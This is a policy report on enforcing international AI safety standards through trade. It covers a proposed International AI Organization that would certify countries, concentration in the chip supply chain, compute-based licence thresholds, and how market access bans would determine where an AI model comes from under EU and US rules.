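# Enforcing international AI standards through trade: market access bans and export controls on computing chips

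## Why AI standards would need enforcement across borders

Governments that agree on safety rules for artificial intelligence could use trade to press other governments into adopting them. They could close their markets to AI products and companies from countries with inadequate rules, and refuse to sell those countries the computer chips that advanced AI depends on. No such system exists for AI yet, but aviation, shipping and banking have older arrangements of roughly this kind, and governments already use some of the legal tools, especially chip export controls, for other purposes.

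One reason to enforce AI standards across borders is that AI models move easily between countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) observes that anyone who holds a model's digital file can copy it exactly, send it over the internet or carry it away on ordinary consumer storage. Many models are also available to users worldwide, through the developer's servers or as published files. If one country requires its companies to check whether a new model would help someone engineer a pathogen, and a neighbouring country does not, people in the first country remain exposed to whatever the neighbour's companies release. A pathogen or fraud campaign designed with one of the neighbour's models can also cross the border.

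Governments are competing for AI investment, and some may be tempted to loosen their laws to attract capital and talent. The lawyer O'Keefe (2024) makes this worry central to his case for international rules in *Chips for Peace*. Trager and colleagues expect a race to the bottom, in which states weaken regulation to give their companies an advantage and the companies then cut corners on safety.

This prediction is based on incentives, and some incentives work against it. Companies under strict rules often lobby for the same rules abroad so that their competitors face the same costs. That motive is thought to have helped bring American industry behind the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI companies also have reason to fear accidents at other companies, since Chernobyl and Fukushima hurt nuclear power far beyond Ukraine and Japan. But companies'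 support for common rules doesn't ensure that every country adopts them. A country that stays outside a common standard keeps whatever business its looser rules attract, and the governments that adopt the standard need some way to remove that advantage.

The proposal by Trager and colleagues needs only a shared minimum standard on threats to public safety. Countries could keep different rules on issues such as privacy, where Europe, the United States and China disagree and will go on disagreeing. The proposal covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that states build for military and intelligence purposes.

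### Some terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, with abilities that could endanger public safety. Developers build a model by *training* it, which means having computers process vast quantities of text, images and other data and gradually adjust billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. A thief would steal these weights, and a developer publishes them when it makes a model freely available. *Running* a model means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task.

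*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-4, its leading 2023 model, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) estimates that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, its 2019 ancestor. Running a finished model for one user takes far less, so many companies and countries can run models that they could never have trained. Rules are therefore most effective before and during training, because a regulator has very little control over a model once its weights have spread beyond the developer's control.

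Several governments also impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Regulators would rather regulate models by what they can do, but they use compute because they often learn a model's capabilities only after training has finished. Compute is a crude proxy, but it lets a company know in advance whether the rule will apply.

The terms *standard*, *licence* and *certification* are also easy to confuse. A *standard* states what someone has to do, such as test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. A *licence* is a government's permission to do something otherwise illegal, such as operate a very large data centre or ship a listed chip abroad. A *certification* is a finding by a trusted body that a company or country meets the standard. It doesn't itself permit anything, but it takes on practical effect when a government decides to trade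 only with those who hold one.

### Who controls the chips

An *AI chip* is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Data centres install thousands of them. Making one takes several steps in several countries, and most of the steps have very few suppliers.

**Design.** Engineers decide what the chip should do and turn that into a blueprint of its circuits, which takes a year or more for a leading chip. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei all design AI chips, though most designers don't own a factory. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025.

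Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The factory coats each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and the machine shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it.

**Fabrication.** The factory then etches away the exposed material, adds another layer and repeats the process, which takes hundreds of steps in all. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. Its only major competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan.

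An AI chip needs very fast memory beside it, or it would sit idle until data arrived. Three companies make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market, Samsung 33 percent and the American firm Micron 18 percent, according to the market research firm Counterpoint (the shares are rounded). Memory has become the most expensive component, and by late 2025 it made up about two thirds of designers' component spending.

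In the final step, packaging, manufacturers mount the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit the connections closely enough together, so the leading designers depend on a TSMC process for this step too.

Some of these steps have no spare capacity. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consumed more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding the phone and computer makers that use most of the rest, but little memory is left to bid for. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory became the tightest during 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a memory shortage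 that should last through 2027. Such shortages add to a government's leverage because a buyer that one supplier turns away will struggle to find another.

The data centres that house the finished chips are also concentrated in a few companies and countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications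 agency ITU, cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suitable for AI in only 32 countries and none in more than 150.

Advocates of chip-based enforcement often compare the AI supply chain with that for nuclear materials. According to Belfield, the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute over 90 percent of the chain's total value. A handful of governments acting together could therefore decide who gets advanced chips in quantity. Probably no other part of AI development would give such a small group as much control, since data, talent and algorithms are all far more widely spread.

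The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is in one respect, because highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas AI chips have many, as O'Keefe concedes. Denying a country these chips also harms its hospitals, universities and ordinary software companies, which makes the refusal more painful and harder to justify.

The leverage also depends on dangerous models continuing to need large numbers of advanced chips. Trager and colleagues say it is unclear whether they will, since better algorithms may let a team with older hardware build something harmful. Belfield grants that his scenarios would lose much of their relevance if that happened. A target country might also make its own chips. China is trying to do so through a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's, but it is still far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as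 Nvidia in 2026.

### Two levers and three purposes

Import bans put pressure on countries that want to sell abroad. Trager and colleagues propose that governments ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A customs or market regulator could then turn away a chatbot from such a country, or a medical scanner whose software relies on a model trained there. Any government can use these bans if foreign companies want to sell in its market.

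Export controls put pressure on a country through its need to buy. The United States has used them on a large scale since October 2022, restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China under rules it has since tightened, extended and partly relaxed. Far fewer governments can use chip export controls than market access bans. Those that can are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and a few other countries that supply equipment and materials.

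A government may use a market access ban or an export control to enforce a standard that any country can meet, to hold back a particular rival, or to shelter its own companies from competition. The restriction stops goods in all three cases, and officials will probably cite safety each time. An observer can tell these purposes apart by asking what the other country could do to end the restriction.

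If a trade restriction is meant to enforce a standard, a foreign country can get it lifted by passing the required law, funding a regulator and letting inspectors in. If it is meant to hold back a rival, no AI law will end it. The American chip controls are mostly of this second kind, since they single out China and do not promise it more chips in return for stricter regulation of its AI companies. If the restriction is meant to protect domestic companies, it lasts as long as they want protection, and a foreign country that meets one requirement may well face another. Trager and colleagues themselves list trade barriers among the ways governments might try to protect their AI industries, yet the proposal would give governments a respectable reason to erect such barriers.

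The same legal tools can serve more than one of these purposes. In *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, the defence analyst Scharre (2024) accepts that some existing controls are about competition with China, but argues that governments could use the same tools to allow chip sales only to countries that track their chips, know who is using them and oversee the safety of training. Any country could in principle meet those conditions.

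A proposal can also fall between a standard that other countries can meet and a restriction on particular countries. O'Keefe would open his club to most states willing to accept its rules on safety, sharing benefits and stopping the spread of dangerous models, but he doesn't settle whether only democracies should be allowed to join. If membership were limited to democracies, China could adopt all of the members' safety rules and still be refused chips, and Beijing would reasonably see the arrangement as similar to the controls it already faces.

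The distinction also affects how to interpret the evidence. Nearly everything known about restricting AI chips comes from attempts to hold China back. That record can show how well controls keep chips out of a country, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a government would change its AI laws to get the chips back, since nobody has made China that offer.

### The rules that exist at the end of 2026

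Existing binding AI rules are national or regional. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. China has binding rules for generative AI services offered to its public. The United States has no comparable federal statute. A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California passed a frontier AI safety law later that year.

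AI is regulated less internationally than within countries. Governments have signed non-binding declarations at a series of AI summits. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, but it sets out broad principles rather than technical requirements. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish a voluntary standard, ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it, but no international body appears to certify countries. Trager and colleagues, O'Keefe, and Belfield each describe an organisation that would judge national AI rules, but governments would first have to create it.

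## Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would examine each country's AI laws and regulators and certify countries that met an agreed minimum, but it would not certify companies or individual models. Members would use their own laws to restrict AI trade with uncertified countries, so the IAIO would not need the power to punish anyone.

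### From agreed standards to lost trade

The governments of the leading AI countries start by setting up regulators, helping other governments build matching ones, and working out which minimum standards they can all accept. Some of them then establish the IAIO. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could begin without waiting for the rest.

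The IAIO would write detailed standards with the national regulators, who would then apply them. A French regulator, for example, would license and inspect French developers under French law. IAIO auditors would examine the regulator, checking whether France had put the standards into its statutes and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues want the auditors to look at results as well. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering and assesses countries on eleven outcomes.

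Many countries couldn't afford a specialist AI regulator. If such a country asked, the IAIO would monitor its companies directly, and the country's own authorities would impose any penalties.

In the last step, each member writes a ban on AI products from uncertified countries into its own law. Members can also stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. But Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since governments already restrict chip sales for other reasons. This weakens the incentive to seek certification, because a rival that expects no chips either way has no reason to reform its AI laws to get them.

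### The three licences

Countries could meet the standards in different ways. Trager and colleagues sketch one version, in which each national regulator licenses models, AI companies and data centres.

A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure compute. Before training, the developer would tell the regulator which data, hardware and training method it planned to use, and it or an outside tester would assess the risks. The regulator would control access to the finished model and any copying or export of its weights. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and record of compliance.

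Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence that barred them from renting computing power to unlicensed companies or for unlicensed projects. They would have to account for every chip they bought and report customers training frontier models. A developer without a licence would then struggle to find a large data centre willing to serve it.

Both numbers were examples, and the authors expected regulators to adjust the compute limit over time. Legislators have since chosen higher ones, as shown by the figures in *Beyond Training* (2026) and in the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

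| Rule | Training compute that triggers it | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO model licence | 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed in 2023 |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force |
| US executive order on AI, reporting duty | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in 2025 |

The existing laws also require less of developers. A developer that passes the European or Californian limit has duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European limit by the end of 2028. Regulators using a limit ten times lower would have to license all of those and many more.

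The data centre licence has almost no counterpart. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the American state laws and finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. An earlier Californian bill would have covered companies that supply compute, but it never became law. The revoked executive order required owners to report computing clusters, but only those capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading chip of 2023.

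The proposal's two numbers match each other much better than they match the limits in these laws. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A thousand of them, working at 40 percent of that speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would need more than nine months to reach the European limit and about eight years to reach the Californian one. If the IAIO adopted California's limit for models, it could therefore exempt far larger data centres and still miss little, and it would have far fewer to monitor.

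### Why the certifiers would judge governments

The main reason to certify countries instead of companies is secrecy. Anyone who checks a frontier developer thoroughly will see its algorithms, data preparation methods and training settings, which are valuable to competitors. International inspectors could pass these on, and hackers could steal whatever the inspectors stored. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against an inspection protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. Under the IAIO, only the home regulator would look inside the company, and Trager and colleagues describe the regulator as a "firewall" between the company and the international body.

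Governments would still have to share some secrets with the IAIO. To set a sensible compute limit, the IAIO must know how much a developer can now achieve with a given amount of compute. If a company finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient, its government can tell the IAIO and risk the method reaching rivals, or keep quiet and leave the limit out of date. Trager and colleagues recommend the precautions that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took in the 1990s when it began to use national intelligence, which included nondisclosure agreements and private briefings for its director general. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. Trager and colleagues concede that leading states would still sometimes withhold information that the public interest required them to share.

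Certifying countries also lets governments choose their own legal methods, and no foreign inspector enters a company unless the home government asks for one. It should be faster in a crisis too, because a national regulator with the right powers can order a company to stop the same day.

The scheme depends on trusting the home regulator. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to an elevator company's and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote him in favour of letting the IAIO monitor companies in countries that want the service. His remark is at least as strong an objection to their arrangement for the leading countries, where a government that wants its AI industry to win would inspect that industry on everyone else's behalf. The better the firewall works, the less the IAIO's auditors can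 learn about the quality of the inspections.

### The nuclear alternative

Many people would prefer an agency with its own inspectors, like the IAEA. Politicians were still making the nuclear comparison in September 2026, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) illustrates.

IAEA inspectors check whether a government's declarations are both correct and complete, a distinction that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies to AI. They visit declared sites, keep accounts of nuclear material, install cameras, study satellite images and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with uncovering undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

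The IAIO would be much weaker at finding undeclared projects, because an auditor who reads a regulator's files learns only about the projects the regulator knows of. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could also track where AI chips are and who owns them, which would help because inspectors can count chips. It would be harder to find out what the chips have trained. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities have no measurable equivalent. An IAEA for AI would therefore also lose some of the original's advantage.

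The IAIO would partly avoid the political limits of nuclear inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works by consent and has no enforcement power of its own. Governments can decline its most intrusive inspections, which belong to a voluntary protocol. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would most need to inspect the countries leading in AI. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where disputes among the great powers can block or delay a response. IAIO members could restrict trade under their own laws without a Security Council vote.

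That advantage in speed would come only after governments had agreed on standards, audited one another and passed the trade laws. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging. By Belfield's count, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement.

Designers who expect deep distrust between the leading powers tend to add national checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an international agency that must protect commercial secrets, but it also has the United States and China each verify compliance separately. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, a leading state could also assess foreign regulators itself. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on doing so, which means a country might hold an IAIO certificate that one of its largest customers didn't accept.

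### Making members enforce the restrictions

International punishments tend to be weak because they also harm the countries that impose them. A member that bans an uncertified country's AI products loses access to useful goods, and if it also bans chip exports to that country, its chip companies lose sales. Each member would prefer to keep trading while the others impose the bans.

Trager and colleagues address the free-rider problem by making the trade restrictions one of the standards. A country that kept trading with uncertified countries would fail its own audit, and the remaining members would have to restrict trade with it as well. Members would therefore enforce the restrictions by default. Those that wanted to stop would have to organise to change the rules, so they would face the free-rider problem instead.

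A little algebra shows when the rule holds. Let *M* be the value to a member of its AI trade with other members, *U* the value of its AI trade with uncertified countries, and *p* the chance that it would really lose certification if it kept up that second trade. Leaving aside what it costs to meet the other standards, the member does better by enforcing as long as

*p* × *M* > *U*

Suppose a member trades $30 billion a year with other members and $5 billion with uncertified countries. It should enforce if it sees more than a one in six chance of losing its certificate. If the largest market, which accounted for $20 billion of the $30 billion, then leaves and becomes uncertified, the member's trade inside the group falls to $10 billion and its trade outside rises to $25 billion. Even the certainty of losing its certificate would no longer persuade it to enforce. If it leaves too, the remaining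 members have even less reason to enforce.

Trager and colleagues warn of this kind of cascade. They think that if a few key markets left, the agreement could collapse or be reduced to a weaker version in which the IAIO only asks members to restrict trade. They also expect the stronger version to be harder to launch, and suggest giving members some time before the duty to enforce takes effect.

Another weakness is that *p* depends on the other members. To withdraw a large country's certificate, they would have to cut themselves off from a large market, and each would have the same reasons as before to hope that another member objected first. The rule should therefore discipline small members well, but the free-rider problem returns when members decide whether to decertify a large one.

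The authors cite a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues of research on treaties as evidence for linking standards to trade. In that review, only trade and finance treaties consistently succeeded, so it gives only indirect support for attaching trade penalties to a safety agreement. It also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to improve other kinds of treaty.

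### Hard cases

The IAIO is supposed to assess how countries enforce their AI laws as well as the laws themselves, but public documents would not give it the evidence to judge enforcement. Schwab and colleagues read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were binding, and only the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They could record the powers that agencies held on paper, but not whether the agencies had the staff, money or skill to use them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information to grade 24 countries. About two thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents.

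Auditors would have to interview regulators, read case files and perhaps watch an inspection. If they applied a demanding standard today, they would fail most of these countries, and might well fail the United States too because it has no federal statute.

A careful company in an uncertified country could be barred from the market even if it tests its models more thoroughly than any competitor abroad, while a careless company in a certified country keeps its access. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't solve this problem. It attests to an audited process for handling risks, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it doesn't show that any particular system is safe. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) instead favours having accredited private bodies certify against recognised standards, with countries accepting one another's certificates.

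A company-level exception would be fairer, but it would relieve the pressure on the home government to improve its laws, because its best exporters would no longer need it to. The proposal itself may offer a compromise. At one point Trager and colleagues describe the import rule as covering where developers train the AI. Under that rule, a careful company could train its model in a certified country, under that country's licences, and sell the product everywhere. Elsewhere they want the whole supply chain to be in certified countries, and then the company would gain nothing by moving its training. Governments would have to choose between these versions.

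The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it allows a certified country's army to build a dangerous system. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are more achievable than arms control and that private companies lead the field anyway. They cite estimates that American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against about $3 billion from the federal government. Those figures support starting with civilian AI, but they are less reassuring about a company that trains a frontier model under a defence contract. Its government could call the project military and keep the auditors out. The country would stay certified and could go on importing chips for the project.

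Finally, a country can meet every standard while its companies build something the standards fail to cover. Compute limits go out of date especially fast. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that took 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²² three years later, far below the proposed licence limit. Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do, because developers now get better results by giving a finished model more computing power while it runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this change as a reason for writing legal thresholds so that regulators can alter them.

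The IAIO would have to decide whether its limit should cover only the largest models or every model above a fixed level of danger. The first aim would require it to keep raising the limit as the largest models grow, while the second would require it to keep lowering the limit and eventually license many small developers.

Revising the standards would be slow in either case. The technical standards meant to support the EU's 2024 AI Act were still incomplete when *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) was published. Trade penalties could slow revision further, since a government has more reason to fight a change that might shut it out of export markets.

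### What has to be true

The case for this kind of enforcement rests on five premises:

1. Certifiers can tell a country that enforces AI standards from one that only has them on paper.
2. Governments can recognise the relevant products and chips and stop them at the border.
3. These restrictions are lawful under world trade rules.
4. An uncertified country loses more from the lost trade than it would by complying.
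5. The members keep enforcing the restrictions when doing so costs them money or offends an ally.

If all five premises hold, governments outside the group have good reason to adopt and apply the standards. But this conclusion can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

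The premises aren't really independent, though. The fourth and fifth are likely to fail together, because if a large market stops enforcing, the penalty shrinks for everyone outside the scheme. The fourth can also hold for some countries and not others. A small exporter of AI services could hardly ignore losing access to the European and American markets, but China might be able to, because it has a vast home market and its own chip programme. The scheme might survive the failure of the third premise if governments cared enough about the restrictions to keep them after losing a trade dispute.

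Even if the argument from these premises is sound, it shows only that countries would comply. Compliance makes people safer only if the standards reduce the danger, and trade penalties can't make up for a test that fails to detect what a model can do.

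## Banning AI products and companies from uncertified countries

A government that bans AI from uncertified countries first has to decide what the ban covers. Suppose a developer in an uncertified country trains a language model, publishes the weights, sells a chatbot that runs on its own servers, and also makes headphones. A company in a certified country then uses the model to help design a hearing aid. A market access ban could cover only the model, or it could also cover the chatbot, the headphones and even the hearing aid.

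### From a single model to a whole supply chain

The narrowest ban covers the model itself, so that nobody in the country may sell it, host it or build it into a product. The regulator needs a list of banned models and a way to recognise them under other names.

A ban on online services also covers models with unpublished weights. Services are easy to find because they need a web address or an app to attract customers. But a developer can quickly change the model behind a service, and a local company can resell the service under its own brand. The regulator therefore has to check regularly which model each service uses.

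A ban on a company covers everything it sells, including goods that have nothing to do with AI, such as headphones. The company loses much more trade than it would under a ban on its AI products alone. Officials don't have to examine any products, so the ban is simple to apply to a company that trades under its own name, but they have to trace ownership through subsidiaries, minority stakes and licensing deals.

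The widest ban covers any good whose production used uncertified AI. The hearing aid would be illegal even if it contained no foreign software. Trager and colleagues leave some doubt about whether they want this. They refer in one place to goods whose supply chains "embody" uncertified AI, which could include the hearing aid, but elsewhere to "relevant AI products", which probably wouldn't.

### Where a model comes from

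Customs officials have long-standing rules for deciding the origin of a chair made in Vietnam from Swedish timber, but no settled rule for AI models. A government could look at where the developer trained the model, where the model runs, or where the developer or its parent company is based, and these tests can give different answers.

| Product | Place of training | Place where it runs | Home of developer or parent |
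|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot served from the uncertified country | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Model from that country, downloaded and hosted locally | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Model that the developer's subsidiary trains and runs in a certified country | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Local company's model, trained on an uncertified model's outputs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Car designed with uncertified AI but with none on board | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

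A government worried about its citizens' data will care most about where a model runs, but a developer can get around a ban based on that by renting servers abroad. A ban based on where a model was trained fits a certification scheme better, because the home regulator is supposed to license models before and during training. But the training location is hard to verify, and a developer may do different stages of training in different countries. The developer's home country is the easiest of the three to check, but a ban based on it would shut out a subsidiary that obeys every rule of the certified country where it operates.

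*Open-weight models*, which anyone can download and adapt, already get different results under these tests. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. These models count as American if the test is where they run, but as Chinese if it is where Alibaba trained them. They also count as Chinese if the test is who developed them, unless Airbnb's changes make Airbnb the developer.

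The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for its AI rules generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary customisation takes far less, so a trade ban that used the same test would very probably count Airbnb's versions of Alibaba's models as Alibaba's.

The rule would not exclude models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A start-up in a certified country could collect a million answers from an uncertified model, train its own model on them there, and pass all three tests, even though its model might have inherited flaws from the original. To keep such a model out, legislators would need a rule that covers models derived from uncertified ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou,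 2026) describes a similar rule in the US Senate's defence bill for 2027. That rule would cover models "substantially derived" from listed Chinese ones through distillation and other methods.

Much would depend on how officials interpret "substantially". The web now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new model has probably learned something from a listed one. If descent decided origin, some Chinese models would also be partly American. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models. Another bill before the U.S. Congress instead uses permission as the test, separating training that follows the model owner's terms from "model extraction attacks". That may protect the owner's property,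 but a developer with permission to use the outputs can still build a dangerous model.

The car in the last row of the table is the hardest case. If its voice assistant runs on an uncertified model, a regulator can treat the assistant as the banned product. But if engineers only used the model to design the suspension, the car contains no trace of it, and crash tests will show whether the suspension is safe. The only reason to ban such a car is to put more pressure on the country that supplied the AI.

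A ban on products made with uncertified AI would put pressure on many innocent manufacturers. If a car has 200 suppliers, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of having used uncertified AI, the chance that none of them did is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. About 87 percent of such cars would therefore break the rule, usually without the carmaker's knowledge. A workable ban would have to exempt AI used only in design, or at least set a generous threshold below which uncertified AI use didn't count.

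### What officials could check

Customs officers can't tell by looking at a device whose AI model it contains, and downloaded models never pass through customs.

A market regulator can use app stores, web addresses and company registers to identify AI services and their sellers. If a company hands over its model files, the regulator can exactly match an unaltered copy of a published model, and comparing weights may also reveal a lightly modified copy. The regulator has much less to compare if the company only provides answers over the internet. Even a complete set of weights doesn't show which country the model was trained in.

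Governments would have to rely on declarations for the rest. The United States already does this for cars, under a January 2025 rule that bans certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware from vehicles that communicate with outside networks. The rule's text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), requires manufacturers to file a declaration at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year. The filing goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs the chip export controls. A senior officer certifies, under penalty for false statements, that no banned supplier was involved in the relevant software. The company or an outside assessor must keep records that identify the supplier and author of each proprietary addition, and BIS can ask to see them. The rule treats a manufacturer that deliberately avoids learning the facts as if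 it knew them.

This system suits an industry in which a few large manufacturers have contracts with their suppliers, but it suits open-weight models much less well. A company can download one without signing anything, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes that others can rename a model and build it into further products without disclosing where it came from. An honest manufacturer might sign a false declaration because a supplier's supplier had not disclosed a model's origin.

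Trager and colleagues point to a stricter method used in forestry, called *chain-of-custody* auditing. Only certified companies may handle certified wood as it passes from forest to shop, and auditors check the records at each stage. The method was designed for goods that inspectors can't tell apart, and Trager and colleagues note that digital files can also be indistinguishable. Applied to AI, it would shift the burden of proof to sellers, who would have to show that every model in a product came from a certified country. Makers of medical scanners could probably do this because they already document their components, but a car company seems unlikely to manage it for every chatbot that its suppliers' engineers consult.

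The American government still lacks even a public list of the companies that use Chinese models. In November 2026, officials were considering making companies post this information on their websites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

### Europe's conditions for entering the market

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law requiring AI companies, including foreign ones, to meet safety conditions before they can sell. It also covers importers and distributors, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it, and report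 serious incidents.

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

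Models already on the market when these duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models, and requiring providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act delayed some of its requirements, mainly those for AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that many of those duties now start in 2027 or 2028, and that the amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role. Most provisions that were not yet in force still took effect in August 2026, according to the timeline in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, although some reports gave the impression that the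 whole law had been postponed.

Under the Act, market access depends on the product and the conduct of the company that provides it. A French developer and a Chinese one have the same substantive duties, regardless of how good their home regulators are. A careful company from a country with no AI law can therefore sell in Europe, whereas the certification scheme would ban it. The Act gives foreign companies a reason to behave well but gives their governments little reason to legislate.

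### American rules on foreign technology

The United States, by contrast, bases its restrictions on the supplier's country. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can block deals in information and communications technology that involve "foreign adversaries" and threaten national security. It used this power to issue the connected-vehicle rule, whose software ban starts with model year 2027 and whose hardware ban starts with model year 2030, according to BIS.

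The rule covers suppliers that are headquartered in, incorporated in, or controlled from China or Russia. Control can mean a large minority stake or a seat on the board, even if the owner never uses its influence. A supplier doesn't fall under the rule merely because some of its engineers are Chinese citizens.

The rule also comes close to a company ban. A carmaker under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars with the covered systems in the United States, even if it builds them there and uses only American software.

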